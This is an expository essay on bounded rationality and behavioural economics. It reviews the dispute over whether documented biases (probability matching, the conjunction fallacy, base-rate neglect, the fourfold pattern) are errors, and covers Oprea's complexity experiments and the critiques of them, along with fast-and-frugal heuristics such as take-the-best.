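Later writers have often combined Simon's definition with the idea of falling short of perfect rationality. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which discusses consent to targeted advertising, quotes Simon's statement that bounded rationality is rational choice within cognitive limits. It then gives bounded rationality as the reason people can't gather and remember everything they need for "a perfectly rational decision". The term thus refers both to a way of choosing rationally and to an obstacle to doing so, which is consistent only if "rational" means something different in each case.

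### Who called people irrational

Dan Ariely, a psychologist and behavioural economist, is the clearest example of someone who described people as irrational. Gigerenzer quotes his claim that "we are not only irrational but predictably irrational", and Ariely used the last two words as the title of a bestselling book. In that phrase, the regularity of people's errors makes the charge of irrationality more serious. Jolls and colleagues welcomed the same regularity because economists can model systematic behaviour.

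Thaler is harder to classify. In 1991 he wrote that "mental illusions should be considered the rule rather than the exception", a much stronger claim about how common errors are than Tversky and Kahneman's "usually effective". In *Nudge*, a 2008 book on policy, he and Sunstein jokingly compared people to the cartoon character Homer Simpson. But he also co-wrote the 1998 article, which states that shortcuts can be rational.

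Journalists were less careful than any of them. A 1987 *Newsweek* feature called most people "woefully muddled information processors", saps and suckers. Gigerenzer chose all these examples to illustrate a view he opposes, so they show that people made the charge but not how common it was. They also show how the qualifications disappeared, since a reader who sees only the list of errors will never learn of the claim that heuristics are "usually effective" overall.

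### Simon's use of the same findings

Simon himself was one of the first to cite Kahneman and Tversky in a major economics lecture. In 1978 he described their work as among the "most dramatic and convincing empirical refutations" of expected utility theory. They had found that in some circumstances people gave far too little weight to what they already knew, and that in others they barely changed their opinions when given new evidence.

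He used these results as evidence against a theory about people, not against the people themselves. When a planet strays from its predicted orbit, astronomers likewise revise the theory. A departure from expected utility counts against the theory if it is meant to describe how people choose, but may count against the person if it is meant as a norm. An economist who uses it both ways has to say whether the theory or the person has failed.

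Simon also thought this evidence was incomplete, calling it "largely negative evidence, evidence of what people do not do". A list of biases could help to discredit economic man, but Simon wanted a replacement, because "you can't beat something with nothing". He looked for positive evidence in research on problem solving, including his own computer models with Allen Newell.

Economists did get a replacement, although it was not Simon's.

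### Why prospect theory travelled faster

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, a model of choice under risk. It keeps the general form of expected utility but changes its two ingredients. In place of the sum of *p* × *u*(*x*), the value of a gamble is the sum of

π(*p*) × *v*(*x*)

where *v* measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now, and π adjusts the weight of each probability. Losses generally count for more than gains of the same size.

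Take the coin bet that pays €20 on heads and costs €10 on tails, which someone who cares only about average winnings accepts. Suppose instead that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, which was Tversky and Kahneman's estimate in 1992, and leave everything else unchanged for simplicity. The value becomes

½ × 20 − ½ × 2.25 × 10 = −1.25

and the person refuses. An economist can obtain this prediction by changing a few terms in a familiar formula, without asking how the person thought about the bet.

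*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) describes behavioural economics in general as adding a correction to the classical prediction, and interprets the correction as a mathematical sign of limited computation. Kahneman saw the method similarly, telling an interviewer, Nunlist, that behavioural economists still assume rationality, with exceptions such as too much faith in small numbers. The method is convenient, but it reverses the order in which Simon worked. He began with what a limited person could do, whereas the correction makes sense only after someone has calculated what an unlimited person would do.

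The citation record fits this explanation. Delcey and colleagues found that the 1979 paper had overtaken Simon's 1955 paper in yearly citations by 1980. By 1985 it had passed the highest level Simon's paper ever reached among economists, although it was still the only paper Kahneman and Tversky had published together in an economics journal.

Delcey and colleagues counted the words economists most often put next to "rational" and "rationality". "Rational expectations" was by far the most common pairing in the 1980s, while "bounded rationality" reached fourth place only in the 1990s. The debate over what rationality means had also grown by then, from 5.76% of the sentences most closely related to rationality in the 1950s to 9.56% in the 1990s.

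Delcey and colleagues identified research communities by linking articles with similar reference lists. The communities around Simon's work were small and soon broke up. By the 2000s, three communities in behavioural economics made up about 30% of the network of articles on rationality.

None of this measures how many economists thought people were irrational. Someone can cite prospect theory as a better description of choice without having an opinion on whether the people it describes are making mistakes.

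### Older and newer behavioural economics

In 2004 Sent distinguished "old" from "new" behavioural economics. As Delcey and colleagues summarise it, the old kind consisted of varied attempts by Simon, George Katona and others to reform economics. The new kind formed around Kahneman and Tversky's work on heuristics and biases. Sent argued that the new kind succeeded partly because it was less radical, and partly because it arrived in the 1980s, when economic theory was facing several other challenges.

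Others have complained that the newer researchers forgot the older ones. The economist Peter Earl wrote in 2022 that Kahneman and Thaler give the impression that behavioural economics started around 1980, and that a cynic might think someone had airbrushed the earlier work out of history. Kahneman's lecture is a partial exception, because in it he wrote that most of his main ideas about thinking had been in Simon's mind long before he and Tversky began working together in 1969. But Kahneman credited Simon without continuing Simon's research, and his comparison of people's choices with optimal ones would have looked much the same if Simon had never written about satisficing.

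In 2015 Ying-Fang Kao and K. Vela Velupillai drew a similar line between "classical" and "modern" behavioural economics, but dated the split earlier, to the 1950s. They traced the classical kind to Simon and the theory of computation, and the modern kind to the psychologist Ward Edwards and the theory of subjective probability. Someone who starts from computation will ask whether a person could have worked out the answer, and someone who starts from probability will ask whether it was right.

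Edwards supervised Tversky's doctorate but had a much higher opinion of people's judgement than Tversky did. He concluded that people are fairly good Bayesians, meaning that they revise their beliefs in roughly the way probability theory requires. He called them conservative because they don't revise their beliefs far enough. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 studies and found that statistical theory was "a good first approximation" to how people draw conclusions from evidence. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky denied that people were Bayesians at all.

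The psychologists Tomás Lejarraga and Ralph Hertwig counted how often researchers had cited each side by 2020, and Gigerenzer reports their results:

| Favourable to people's judgement | Citations | Unfavourable | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and Beach, 1967 | 479 | Tversky and Kahneman, 1974 | over 15,000 |
| Edwards and co-authors, 1965 | 214 | Kahneman and Tversky, 1972 | 5,815 |

The unfavourable papers have about thirty times as many citations. Gigerenzer calls this citation bias, and it would be if authors knew of the favourable studies and left them out. But the 1974 paper also founded a research programme, named three heuristics and appeared in *Science*, so it would have attracted many more citations even from scrupulous authors. Two pairs of papers are not enough to separate these causes. Either way, a reader who followed the references after 1974 was much more likely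 to find the unfavourable verdict.

Edwards and his former student Tversky both compared people's judgments with the rules of probability, so the norm alone cannot explain why Edwards found people to be fairly good statisticians and Tversky found systematic error. Their tasks also differed. In the older experiments people often watched balls come out of an urn and could learn over many trials, whereas Kahneman and Tversky usually gave them a short written problem and asked for a single answer.

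## Do the recorded biases show bad reasoning?

People can depart from a norm without reasoning badly. They may have understood the question differently from the experimenter, or faced a calculation that wasn't worth the effort. Researchers have tested both explanations by changing the task and checking whether the bias goes away.

### Guessing the next symbol

In Simon's prediction task, where a random sequence is 70% X and 30% O, most people predict X about as often as it appears. Psychologists call this event matching or probability matching. Someone who predicts X on a share *q* of the trials can expect to be right on a share

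0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

This rises with *q*, so matching scores 58% and always predicting X scores 70%, the most anyone can expect.

Looking for a pattern, as Simon suspected subjects do, can improve their expected score. Suppose someone has 1,000 predictions to make and spends the first 100 looking for a pattern, matching as they go. They get 12 fewer of those right than if they had always predicted the more common outcome. If they find a pattern, they get the other 900 right instead of 630, a gain of 270. The search raises their expected score if their chance of finding a pattern is above 12/270, or about 4%. The subject, unlike the experimenter, doesn't know that the chance is zero.

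Later experiments gave Simon's suggestion some support. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) found that people who matched when there was no pattern were more likely to find one when there was. Wolford and colleagues (2004) found that people came closer to always predicting the more common event when a second task occupied their verbal memory. Their scores improved, presumably because the distraction stopped them looking for patterns. Matching is also easier to overcome than Simon believed. Shanks and colleagues (2002) offered large rewards, regular feedback and long practice, and a large proportion of their subjects learned to choose the more likely option every time.

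But some people match when they have no sequence to study. West and Stanovich (2003) gave students a written problem and asked them to pick one of five strategies in advance. About 35% picked matching, and about as many picked the best strategy.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, describes a more decisive test by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues (2019), who had subjects bet by dividing tickets between two possible events. In one version, subjects received the average value of their bet for certain, so they had nothing to predict. With Simon's frequencies, moving a ticket from O to X would always raise its value from 0.3 to 0.7 of a prize. Matching was only about 8 percentage points less common in this version than when chance decided the payment. Anyone who understands those terms and still splits the tickets is knowingly accepting a smaller payment.

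### Linda the bank teller

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

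Hardly anyone disputes the rule, but some psychologists doubt that the students broke it. In conversation, someone who hears "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57% of subjects still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. People also often use "probable" to mean "plausible", and Linda's story is more plausible if she is a feminist as well as a bank teller.

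Asking about numbers of people avoids that second ambiguity. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked another group how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share fell to 25%. Fiedler (1988) asked how many of 100 people like Linda would be bank tellers and how many would be feminist bank tellers. Errors fell from 91% to 22%.

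Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that many people had not made a mistake about probability, and that the new wording only made the question clear. Kahneman and Tversky thought that picturing 100 people helps someone notice that one group lies inside the other. On their account, many people had made an error on the original question, and the new wording helped them avoid it.

Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They pointed out that they had reported the effect of frequency wording themselves, and that judgements of frequency can also be biased. In one of their earlier experiments, people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would find in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, which includes all the "-ing" words, and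 their median answer was 4.7. Neither question used the word "probable", so that word cannot explain the result. But each group saw only one of the questions, so no individual had contradicted themselves.

Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), the three called this an adversarial collaboration. Hertwig claimed that frequency wording eliminates the conjunction effect, and attributed earlier results partly to the word "and". An invitation to "friends and relatives" includes people who are only one or the other, so some subjects might have counted every bank teller plus every feminist. He proposed two clearer phrases, "who are" and "and are". Kahneman expected only the first to work.

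Frequency wording alone did not eliminate the effect with any of the phrases. The effect disappeared with both of Hertwig's phrases when the experimenters removed the unrelated categories they had mixed in with the important ones. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what this meant.

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with 1,032 people. They found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, and their results did not support Hertwig's explanation about "and". So the error is real, but it depends heavily on how easily people can see that one group contains the other.

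### Drawing from a real urn

The interpretation of Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 experiment on base rates (how common something is in a population) also depends on what subjects believed. They told one group that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that the numbers were reversed. Each subject read descriptions supposedly picked at random and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

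They should have been much further apart. If a description leaves someone at 50% when only 30 of the 100 people are engineers, it must favour "engineer" by 7 to 3, just enough to cancel the base rate. With 70 engineers, the odds should be

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9

which is a probability of about 84%.

That calculation assumes that the subjects believed the descriptions were drawn at random. A subject might suspect that a psychologist had picked them, in which case the mix of engineers and lawyers would tell the subject little. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) had subjects draw the descriptions from an urn themselves and found that their judgements came closer to the Bayesian answer than to neglect of the base rate.

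Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had never said people always ignore base rates, and had described conditions in which people use them. Giving base rates too little weight would still be a bias. But the urn experiment makes it harder to infer a general defect in reasoning from the written problem, since seeing the draw changed people's answers considerably.

### Who gives the standard answer?

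Stanovich and West studied which people depart from the norms. In 1998 they gave the Linda problem to 150 students, of whom 121 made the conjunction error. The other 29 had scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT, the American college admission test. West and Stanovich later found that, in the prediction task, people who preferred the best strategy had higher cognitive ability than those who matched.

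Stanovich and West argued that the standard norms gain support when abler students are more likely to give the standard answer. If careful thinkers had good reasons to reject the norm or interpret the question differently, abler students shouldn't give that answer more often than others. The argument doesn't support every norm, because on some base-rate problems, including one about a medical test, Stanovich and West found that abler students were no more likely to give the standard answer.

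More able students may also be better at guessing what an examiner wants, or have taken more statistics. Even if the norm is right, an error that becomes rarer with ability may come from limited computing power, the subject of Simon's theory, rather than carelessness. Stanovich and West found, however, that students who were more willing to think open-mindedly also did better, even after allowing for ability. So some students probably could have found the standard answer but didn't try hard enough.

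### What inconsistency costs

One argument for the norms is that breaking them should cost people something. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay €1 to swap B for A, another €1 to swap A for C, and another €1 to swap C for B. They would then have B again and €3 less. Economists call this a money pump.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found little evidence that people are poorer, less healthy or less happy because they violate rules of consistency, for example by having preferences that run in a circle or change with the wording. It is also hard to keep taking money from people by exploiting their inconsistent preferences, a scheme known as a money pump. When Chu and Chu (1990) repeatedly took money from people whose preferences reversed, the reversals soon subsided.

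The value of this evidence depends on how likely researchers were to detect harm. Suppose someone initially thinks it 50% likely that incoherence does serious harm. If existing studies had a 90% chance of detecting real harm, finding none should lower that belief to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If they had a 10% chance, it should fall only to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Most experimenters who record a preference reversal never check the subject's finances, so for wealth and health the second case is probably closer to the truth.

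Choi and colleagues (2014) measured how consistently members of Dutch households chose between simple gambles. People who were one standard deviation more consistent had 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for differences such as income and education. Consistency may not have caused the difference, since people who take care over an experiment may also take care of their savings. But the result makes it hard to treat incoherence as harmless in general. Arkes and colleagues have a stronger case when they ask researchers to measure the harm instead of assuming it.

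### Boxes without risk

It can be hard to tell whether someone choosing between gambles has made a mistake. Suppose a person values a 10% chance of $25 at $5, twice its expected value. They may have misjudged the gamble, or they may enjoy long shots. Prospect theory can describe the choice in either case by giving extra weight to the small probability.

Oprea, an economist, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. For example, 90 boxes might contain $25 and ten might contain nothing. In the lottery version, a person who takes the set receives the contents of one box opened at random, which gives a 90% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, all the boxes are opened and the person receives the total divided by 100. In this example the payment is always $22.50, so a person's attitude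 to risk gives no reason to value it at any other amount.

Oprea measured what each set was worth to a person by having them choose between the set and a guaranteed payment that rose in steps of $1. Their valuation was the payment at which they switched from the set to the money.

With lotteries, he found the usual results, which psychologists call the fourfold pattern:

| | Small chance (10% or 25%) | Large chance (75% or 90%) |
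|---|---|---|
| **Gaining $25** | People value it too highly | People value it too little |
| **Losing $25** | People pay too much to avoid it | People pay too little to avoid it |

Here, "too much" and "too little" are relative to the average payment. Oprea found the same pattern with mirrors, about 97% as strong, even though mirrors involve no probabilities that people could misjudge.

He found something similar for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Suppose 50 boxes contain a loss of $10 and 50 contain a gain of $14. As a lottery, this has a 50% chance of losing money, and a cautious person might refuse it. As a mirror, it pays $2 for certain. People often held out for larger gains in both versions, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors.

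People who deviated more with mirrors also tended to deviate more with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62 for deviations in the direction prospect theory predicts. Of the 184 people in the main experiment, 82% showed the pattern in mirrors and 14% showed it only in lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk came from the difficulty of working out what a lottery was worth to the chooser.

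Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so the arithmetic was apparently not the main obstacle. Oprea suspects that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and make a casual estimate instead. He cites Simon's 1955 paper for the idea that people use an easier procedure when the best one takes too much effort.

A single rough procedure could produce the whole fourfold pattern. Suppose someone's valuation is 70% of the true value plus 30% of the midpoint, which is $12.50 for sets worth between $0 and $25. They would value the $2.50 mirror at

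0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50

and the $22.50 mirror at $19.50. Small amounts come out too high and large ones too low. With losses, the same rule makes a certain loss of $2.50 feel like $5.50 and one of $22.50 feel like $19.50, so the person pays too much to avoid the first and too little to avoid the second.

### Were the subjects confused?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argued in their 2025 *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* that Oprea's results came from a confusing experiment. Simonsohn summarised their case on the blog Data Colada. Before valuing the boxes, subjects answered questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among those who got every question right, the median valuation of a mirror was its true worth, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

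Confusion could have produced Oprea's findings in two ways. Subjects who mistook a mirror for a lottery would value it according to their real attitudes to risk. Subjects who answered at random would tend to choose values near the middle of the price list, overvaluing small amounts and undervaluing large ones. About 21% of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent valuations, a sign of carelessness, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. For example, some put a higher value on a 10% chance of $25 than on a 90% chance. Among those who answered every question correctly, the figure was still 12.4%.

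Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, replied that the questions were meant to teach people the rules and had done so. Subjects had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and mistakes about mirrors fell by more than half over the questions. Only 10% of subjects consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. He also showed that even among subjects who had made no mistakes, mean valuations of mirrors departed from the true values in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained about as strong.

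Much of this disagreement is about means and medians, and both sides can be right about the numbers. If six people value a $2.50 mirror at $2.50 and four value it at $7.50, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $4.50. Most of them are right, but all the mistakes are overvaluations. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the median because the question is about people, not dollars, and because only 3% of the error-free subjects valued the $2.50 mirror at close to the mean. He thought the share of people showing each pattern was more informative than the mean or the median. Oprea was more interested in the direction of the mistakes than in how many people made them.

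The two sides agree more than this suggests. Both accept that a tendency to answer near the middle of the list would produce the fourfold pattern. Simonsohn calls this tendency measurement error, whereas Oprea says it is one of the shortcuts he wanted to measure. The important question is how common the tendency was in other experiments. If Oprea's boxes confused people much more than ordinary lotteries do, his results can't show how much of the earlier evidence came from shortcuts.

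Simple choices between two options are a better test, because random answers pull the result towards an even split instead of towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. Results from such tests conflict. Simonsohn reports an experiment by George Wu in which people treated lotteries and mirrors very differently, while Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated them almost identically. Oprea adds that Vieider's subjects gave few incoherent answers, which is evidence against confusion explaining all of Oprea's own findings.

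Oprea has also limited his claims. He says his argument does not require mirrors and lotteries to produce equal errors, and that real attitudes to risk may exist. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, he denied that he wanted to replace prospect theory with "complexity". Prospect theory can describe people's choices whether they result from preference or mistake. He called his longer response an initial one and left the high rate of incoherent valuations for later.

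In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied two other patterns in a much larger test, with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. One is refusing small but favourable gambles. The other is the common ratio effect, in which most people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a person who maximises expected utility would choose the same way in both.

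Bernheim and colleagues found both patterns in risk-free versions of the tasks, as Oprea's approach would predict. But when they emphasised that there was no risk, or counted only the tasks that people had understood, the patterns became much weaker in the risk-free tasks while remaining strong in the risky ones. They concluded that finding the same pattern in a risk-free task is not reliable evidence that people have made a mistake in a risky one.

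Their experiment covers different patterns from Oprea's, so it does not directly overturn his findings, but it does show that his method can give misleading results when people overlook the absence of risk. The evidence so far supports a modest version of his conclusion, that some of the fourfold pattern comes from rough valuation, but nobody has established how much.

### Knowing that you are unsure

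Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study the same problem by measuring what they call cognitive uncertainty, a person's uncertainty about which decision is best given their own preferences. After someone chooses between a lottery and a guaranteed payment, the experimenter asks how certain they are that this was their best decision. This differs from uncertainty about whether the lottery will pay. A person might be certain that buying a lottery ticket is right for them while expecting to lose, or know exactly what two pension plans will pay and still be unsure which to choose.

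In 2023 Enke and Graeber connected cognitive uncertainty to several biases, including probability weighting and failures to revise beliefs as probability theory requires. People who felt less sure tended to respond less to changes in the numbers, which fits the rule of thumb in which valuations move towards the middle. This also suggests that many people know their answers are rough. Oprea's subjects seemed to know this too, since those who reported paying less attention or having less confidence in their choices showed stronger patterns in both lotteries and mirrors.

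Bernheim and colleagues questioned whether low confidence is a sign of error. In their experiments, people who refused favourable small gambles were more confident than people who accepted them. If low confidence were a sign of error, the people who accepted would be the more suspect group, even though they behaved more like the standard theory. The main reason people gave most often for feeling uncertain was that they couldn't know what they would get. They may have been worried about luck, not the quality of their decision.

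Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that gave not knowing the payment as the main reason, people said that it made it hard to tell which option they preferred. In the other 26%, they said that they were simply unsure how much money they would get. Enke and Graeber also analysed 948 lottery problems from an earlier study in which people faced each problem five times. People changed their minds more often when a lottery's possible payments were further apart, which suggests that risk itself makes a choice harder.

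That is a good answer to the charge that people misunderstood the question, but Enke and Graeber concede that cognitive uncertainty does not reliably identify mistakes and that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about this. They now suggest that many biases may reflect imperfect information about one's own preferences. For example, a saver who doesn't know how much risk they can tolerate might sensibly put half their money in shares and half in bonds. That mix may not suit them best, but given what they know about themselves, it isn't obvious what they should have done differently.

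Researchers are also trying to measure how much errors distort estimates of people's preferences. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) points out that in most tasks used to measure risk-taking, a person who chooses at random appears risk-seeking, so errors due to lower cognitive ability can be mistaken for a preference for risk. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, found that people made fewer errors when effort was easier or more worthwhile. On a complex but commonly used task, ignoring those errors biased the estimate of risk aversion by 50% for the median person.

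Inconsistent choices do not always come from difficulty. In *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025), people chose repeatedly between the same pairs of lotteries. Neither the difficulty of the task nor mental load explained why their choices varied. They varied more often when prominent features favoured different lotteries, such as when one lottery had a higher chance of the top prize but also a higher chance of the lowest. Some people may be mixing their choices deliberately, as a diner who likes two dishes might alternate between them.

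### Errors, disputed norms and difficult choices

Kahneman's own test is whether a choice conflicts with a rule that the person would endorse. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they wanted their choices to follow various rules of expected utility theory, and most did. When their choices then broke a rule they had endorsed, many changed the choices. These changes are better evidence of a mistake than the broken rule alone, though people may also feel some pressure to agree with a rule that an experimenter has just explained.

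Some of these findings are errors. Others depend on the task or the norm, or come at least partly from the difficulty of the computation:

| Finding | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting bets when the payment is certain | Error | It loses money whatever the person's attitude to risk |
| Rating Linda as more likely to be a feminist bank teller | Error | It breaks a rule few people reject, and most avoid it when they see how the groups overlap |
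| Matching in a sequence that may have a pattern | Depends on the task | The search can be worth the predictions it costs |
| Neglecting base rates in a written problem | Depends on the task | People use them more when they see the random draw |
| The common ratio effect | Depends on the norm | It persists when people understand the task, and may be a preference |
| Misvaluing mirrors | Computational difficulty | People use rough estimates, though some may have misunderstood the payment |
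| The fourfold pattern in lotteries | Partly computational difficulty | Rough estimates can produce it, but so can attitudes to risk |

Misvaluing a mirror could also count as an error, since anyone who does the sum can see the correct answer. Bernheim and colleagues distinguish mistakes from improvable choices, which are choices that someone with the same goals and information would make differently if they were better at calculating. A choice made using a shortcut can be improvable without being a mistake if the shortcut saves enough effort.

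Oprea's payments show how much this can matter. Suppose Mara is in his main experiment and would accept any certain amount from $20 up in place of the $22.50 mirror. She loses money only if the experimenter pays her for one of the rows offering $20, $21 or $22, where she gives up $2.50, $1.50 or $0.50. Subjects had a 20% chance of being paid for one row from one of 28 tasks. If each list had about 25 rows, Mara's careless valuation costs her, on average,

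0.2 × 1/28 × (2.50 + 1.50 + 0.50)/25 ≈ $0.0013

or roughly an eighth of a cent. When Oprea gave students five times the stakes and more training, the fourfold pattern became substantially smaller in both lotteries and mirrors.

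## Two programmes that study the procedure

A score against a norm measures how far a person's answer is from the standard one. It doesn't show how the person reached that answer, or whether another method would have served them better. Two research programmes study the methods. Psychologists who work on ecological rationality specify a simple heuristic and look for the environments in which it succeeds. Researchers who use resource-rational analysis start with a problem and the mind's limited resources, and work out which procedure would make the best use of those resources. Both groups claim Simon as a predecessor, but they disagree about whether maximisation belongs in his theory.

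### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, wanted a model of a heuristic precise enough to run on a computer, which "availability" and "representativeness" were not. They proposed take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things is higher on some scale. Their main example is judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants.

The rule uses cues, which are facts that suggest the answer without guaranteeing it. For example, a city with a football team in the top league is probably larger than a city without one. A cue's validity is how often it is correct when it distinguishes between two cities. In pairs where only one city has a top-league team, that city is larger 87% of the time, so this cue's validity is 87%.

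A person who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. A person who has heard of both follows three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that is true of one city and not of the other.
3. Pick the city it is true of, and ignore the remaining cues.

If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses. Here is the rule applied to Hamburg and Cologne:

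| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No | Continue |
| Former exposition site | 91% | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| Top-league football team | 87% | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No | Stop and pick Hamburg |
| One-letter number plate | 75% | No | Yes | Never consulted |

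Hamburg is the right answer, with 1.65 million people in the data to Cologne's 0.95 million. The number-plate cue favours Cologne, but the rule stops before reaching it. Someone who counted how many of the nine cues were true of each city would get five for both and have to guess.

The rule can also fail. Essen and Dortmund are both former exposition sites, but only Dortmund had a top-league team, so take-the-best picks Dortmund as the larger city, even though Essen had about 28,000 more people.

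Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best to Simon's satisficing because a person using take-the-best stops at the first reason that favours one option. No number of weaker reasons can outweigh that reason. The rule therefore breaks with the usual economic assumption that enough of one good thing can make up for the lack of another.

To test the rule, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and asked them about all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities. Take-the-best got 65.8% right on average. Multiple regression, which weights the cues to best fit the known populations, got 65.7%. Counting the cues in a city's favour got 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up about six facts per pair, while the other methods used all twenty.

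Two further methods, which also subtracted points for cues that a city lacked, got only about 62% right because they sometimes preferred a city that the simulated person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made them favour recognised cities, the difference disappeared. So the contest was close to a tie, which was still surprising for a rule that ignored more than two thirds of the facts.

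Recognition also produced cases in which knowing less helped. In a survey of 26 Chicago students, the German cities they had heard of were larger than the ones they hadn't in about 80% of comparisons. Suppose someone has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them. They can use recognition on about half the pairs and must guess on the rest, so they score

½ × 80% + ½ × 50% = 65%

Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing else about them must always guess, and scores 50%.

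### Why ignoring information can improve a forecast

In that contest, regression set its weights using the true populations of the same cities it was later asked about. People usually have to judge new cases from a limited number of old ones, and ignoring information can be a real advantage there. Statisticians explain this by splitting the average squared error of a forecast into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

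Bias here has a narrower meaning than in the psychology of judgement. It is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many possible samples of data. Variance measures how much the method's predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is variation that no method can predict.

Suppose a café owner wants to forecast how many customers will come next Saturday. Saturdays average 110 customers and other days average 100, though the owner doesn't know this. Each day's total varies randomly by about 20 in either direction, a variance of 400. The owner could average past Saturdays, or ignore the day of the week and average all past days.

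With two weeks of records, the Saturday average has no bias, but it uses only two days, so its variance is 400/2 = 200. The average of all fourteen days is about 8.6 too low for a Saturday, which gives a squared bias of about 73. Its variance is 400/14 ≈ 29, so its avoidable error totals 102, about half that of the Saturday average.

| Weeks of records | Error using Saturdays only | Error using all days |
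|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 102 |
| 4 | 100 | 88 |
| 5 | 80 | 85 |
| 20 | 20 | 76 |

These figures leave out the noise, which adds 400 to both columns. From the fifth week on, the owner does better by taking the day into account. The better method therefore depends on how much data the owner has, as well as on how different Saturdays really are.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give a similar example using London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of different complexity to samples of 30 days. More complex curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple one was best at predicting other days. The complex curves had followed accidental warm and cold spells as if they were part of the seasonal pattern.

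Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how cues overlap. For instance, being a state capital may be a weaker clue to a city's size once we know that the city has a top-league team. A more careful version would recalculate each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues failed to separate. It fits known cases better, but when there are few cases to learn from, many of the recalculated validities are wrong. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that, on the city data, this version predicted new cases less well than plain take-the-best.

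### The forecasting contest and its critics

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested the methods on 20 sets of data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They set up each method on half of the data and tested it on the other half:

| Method | Cues looked up | Right on the old half | Right on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
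| Counting cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was best at fitting known cases and worst at predicting new ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences of decision theorists to guess the outcome beforehand. The experienced ones consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that it would do better.

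But ordinary regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce. In 2003, Nick Chater and three colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger methods, including a neural network and a program that learns decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Henry Brighton objected that Chater's team had tested the methods on all the cities, including those they had learned from, which rewards memorising. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

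More recently, Gigerenzer has cited tests of heuristics against random forests and support vector machines, two powerful machine-learning methods. His group found data sets on which the heuristics predicted as well or better, but the tests do not show how often people face similar problems.

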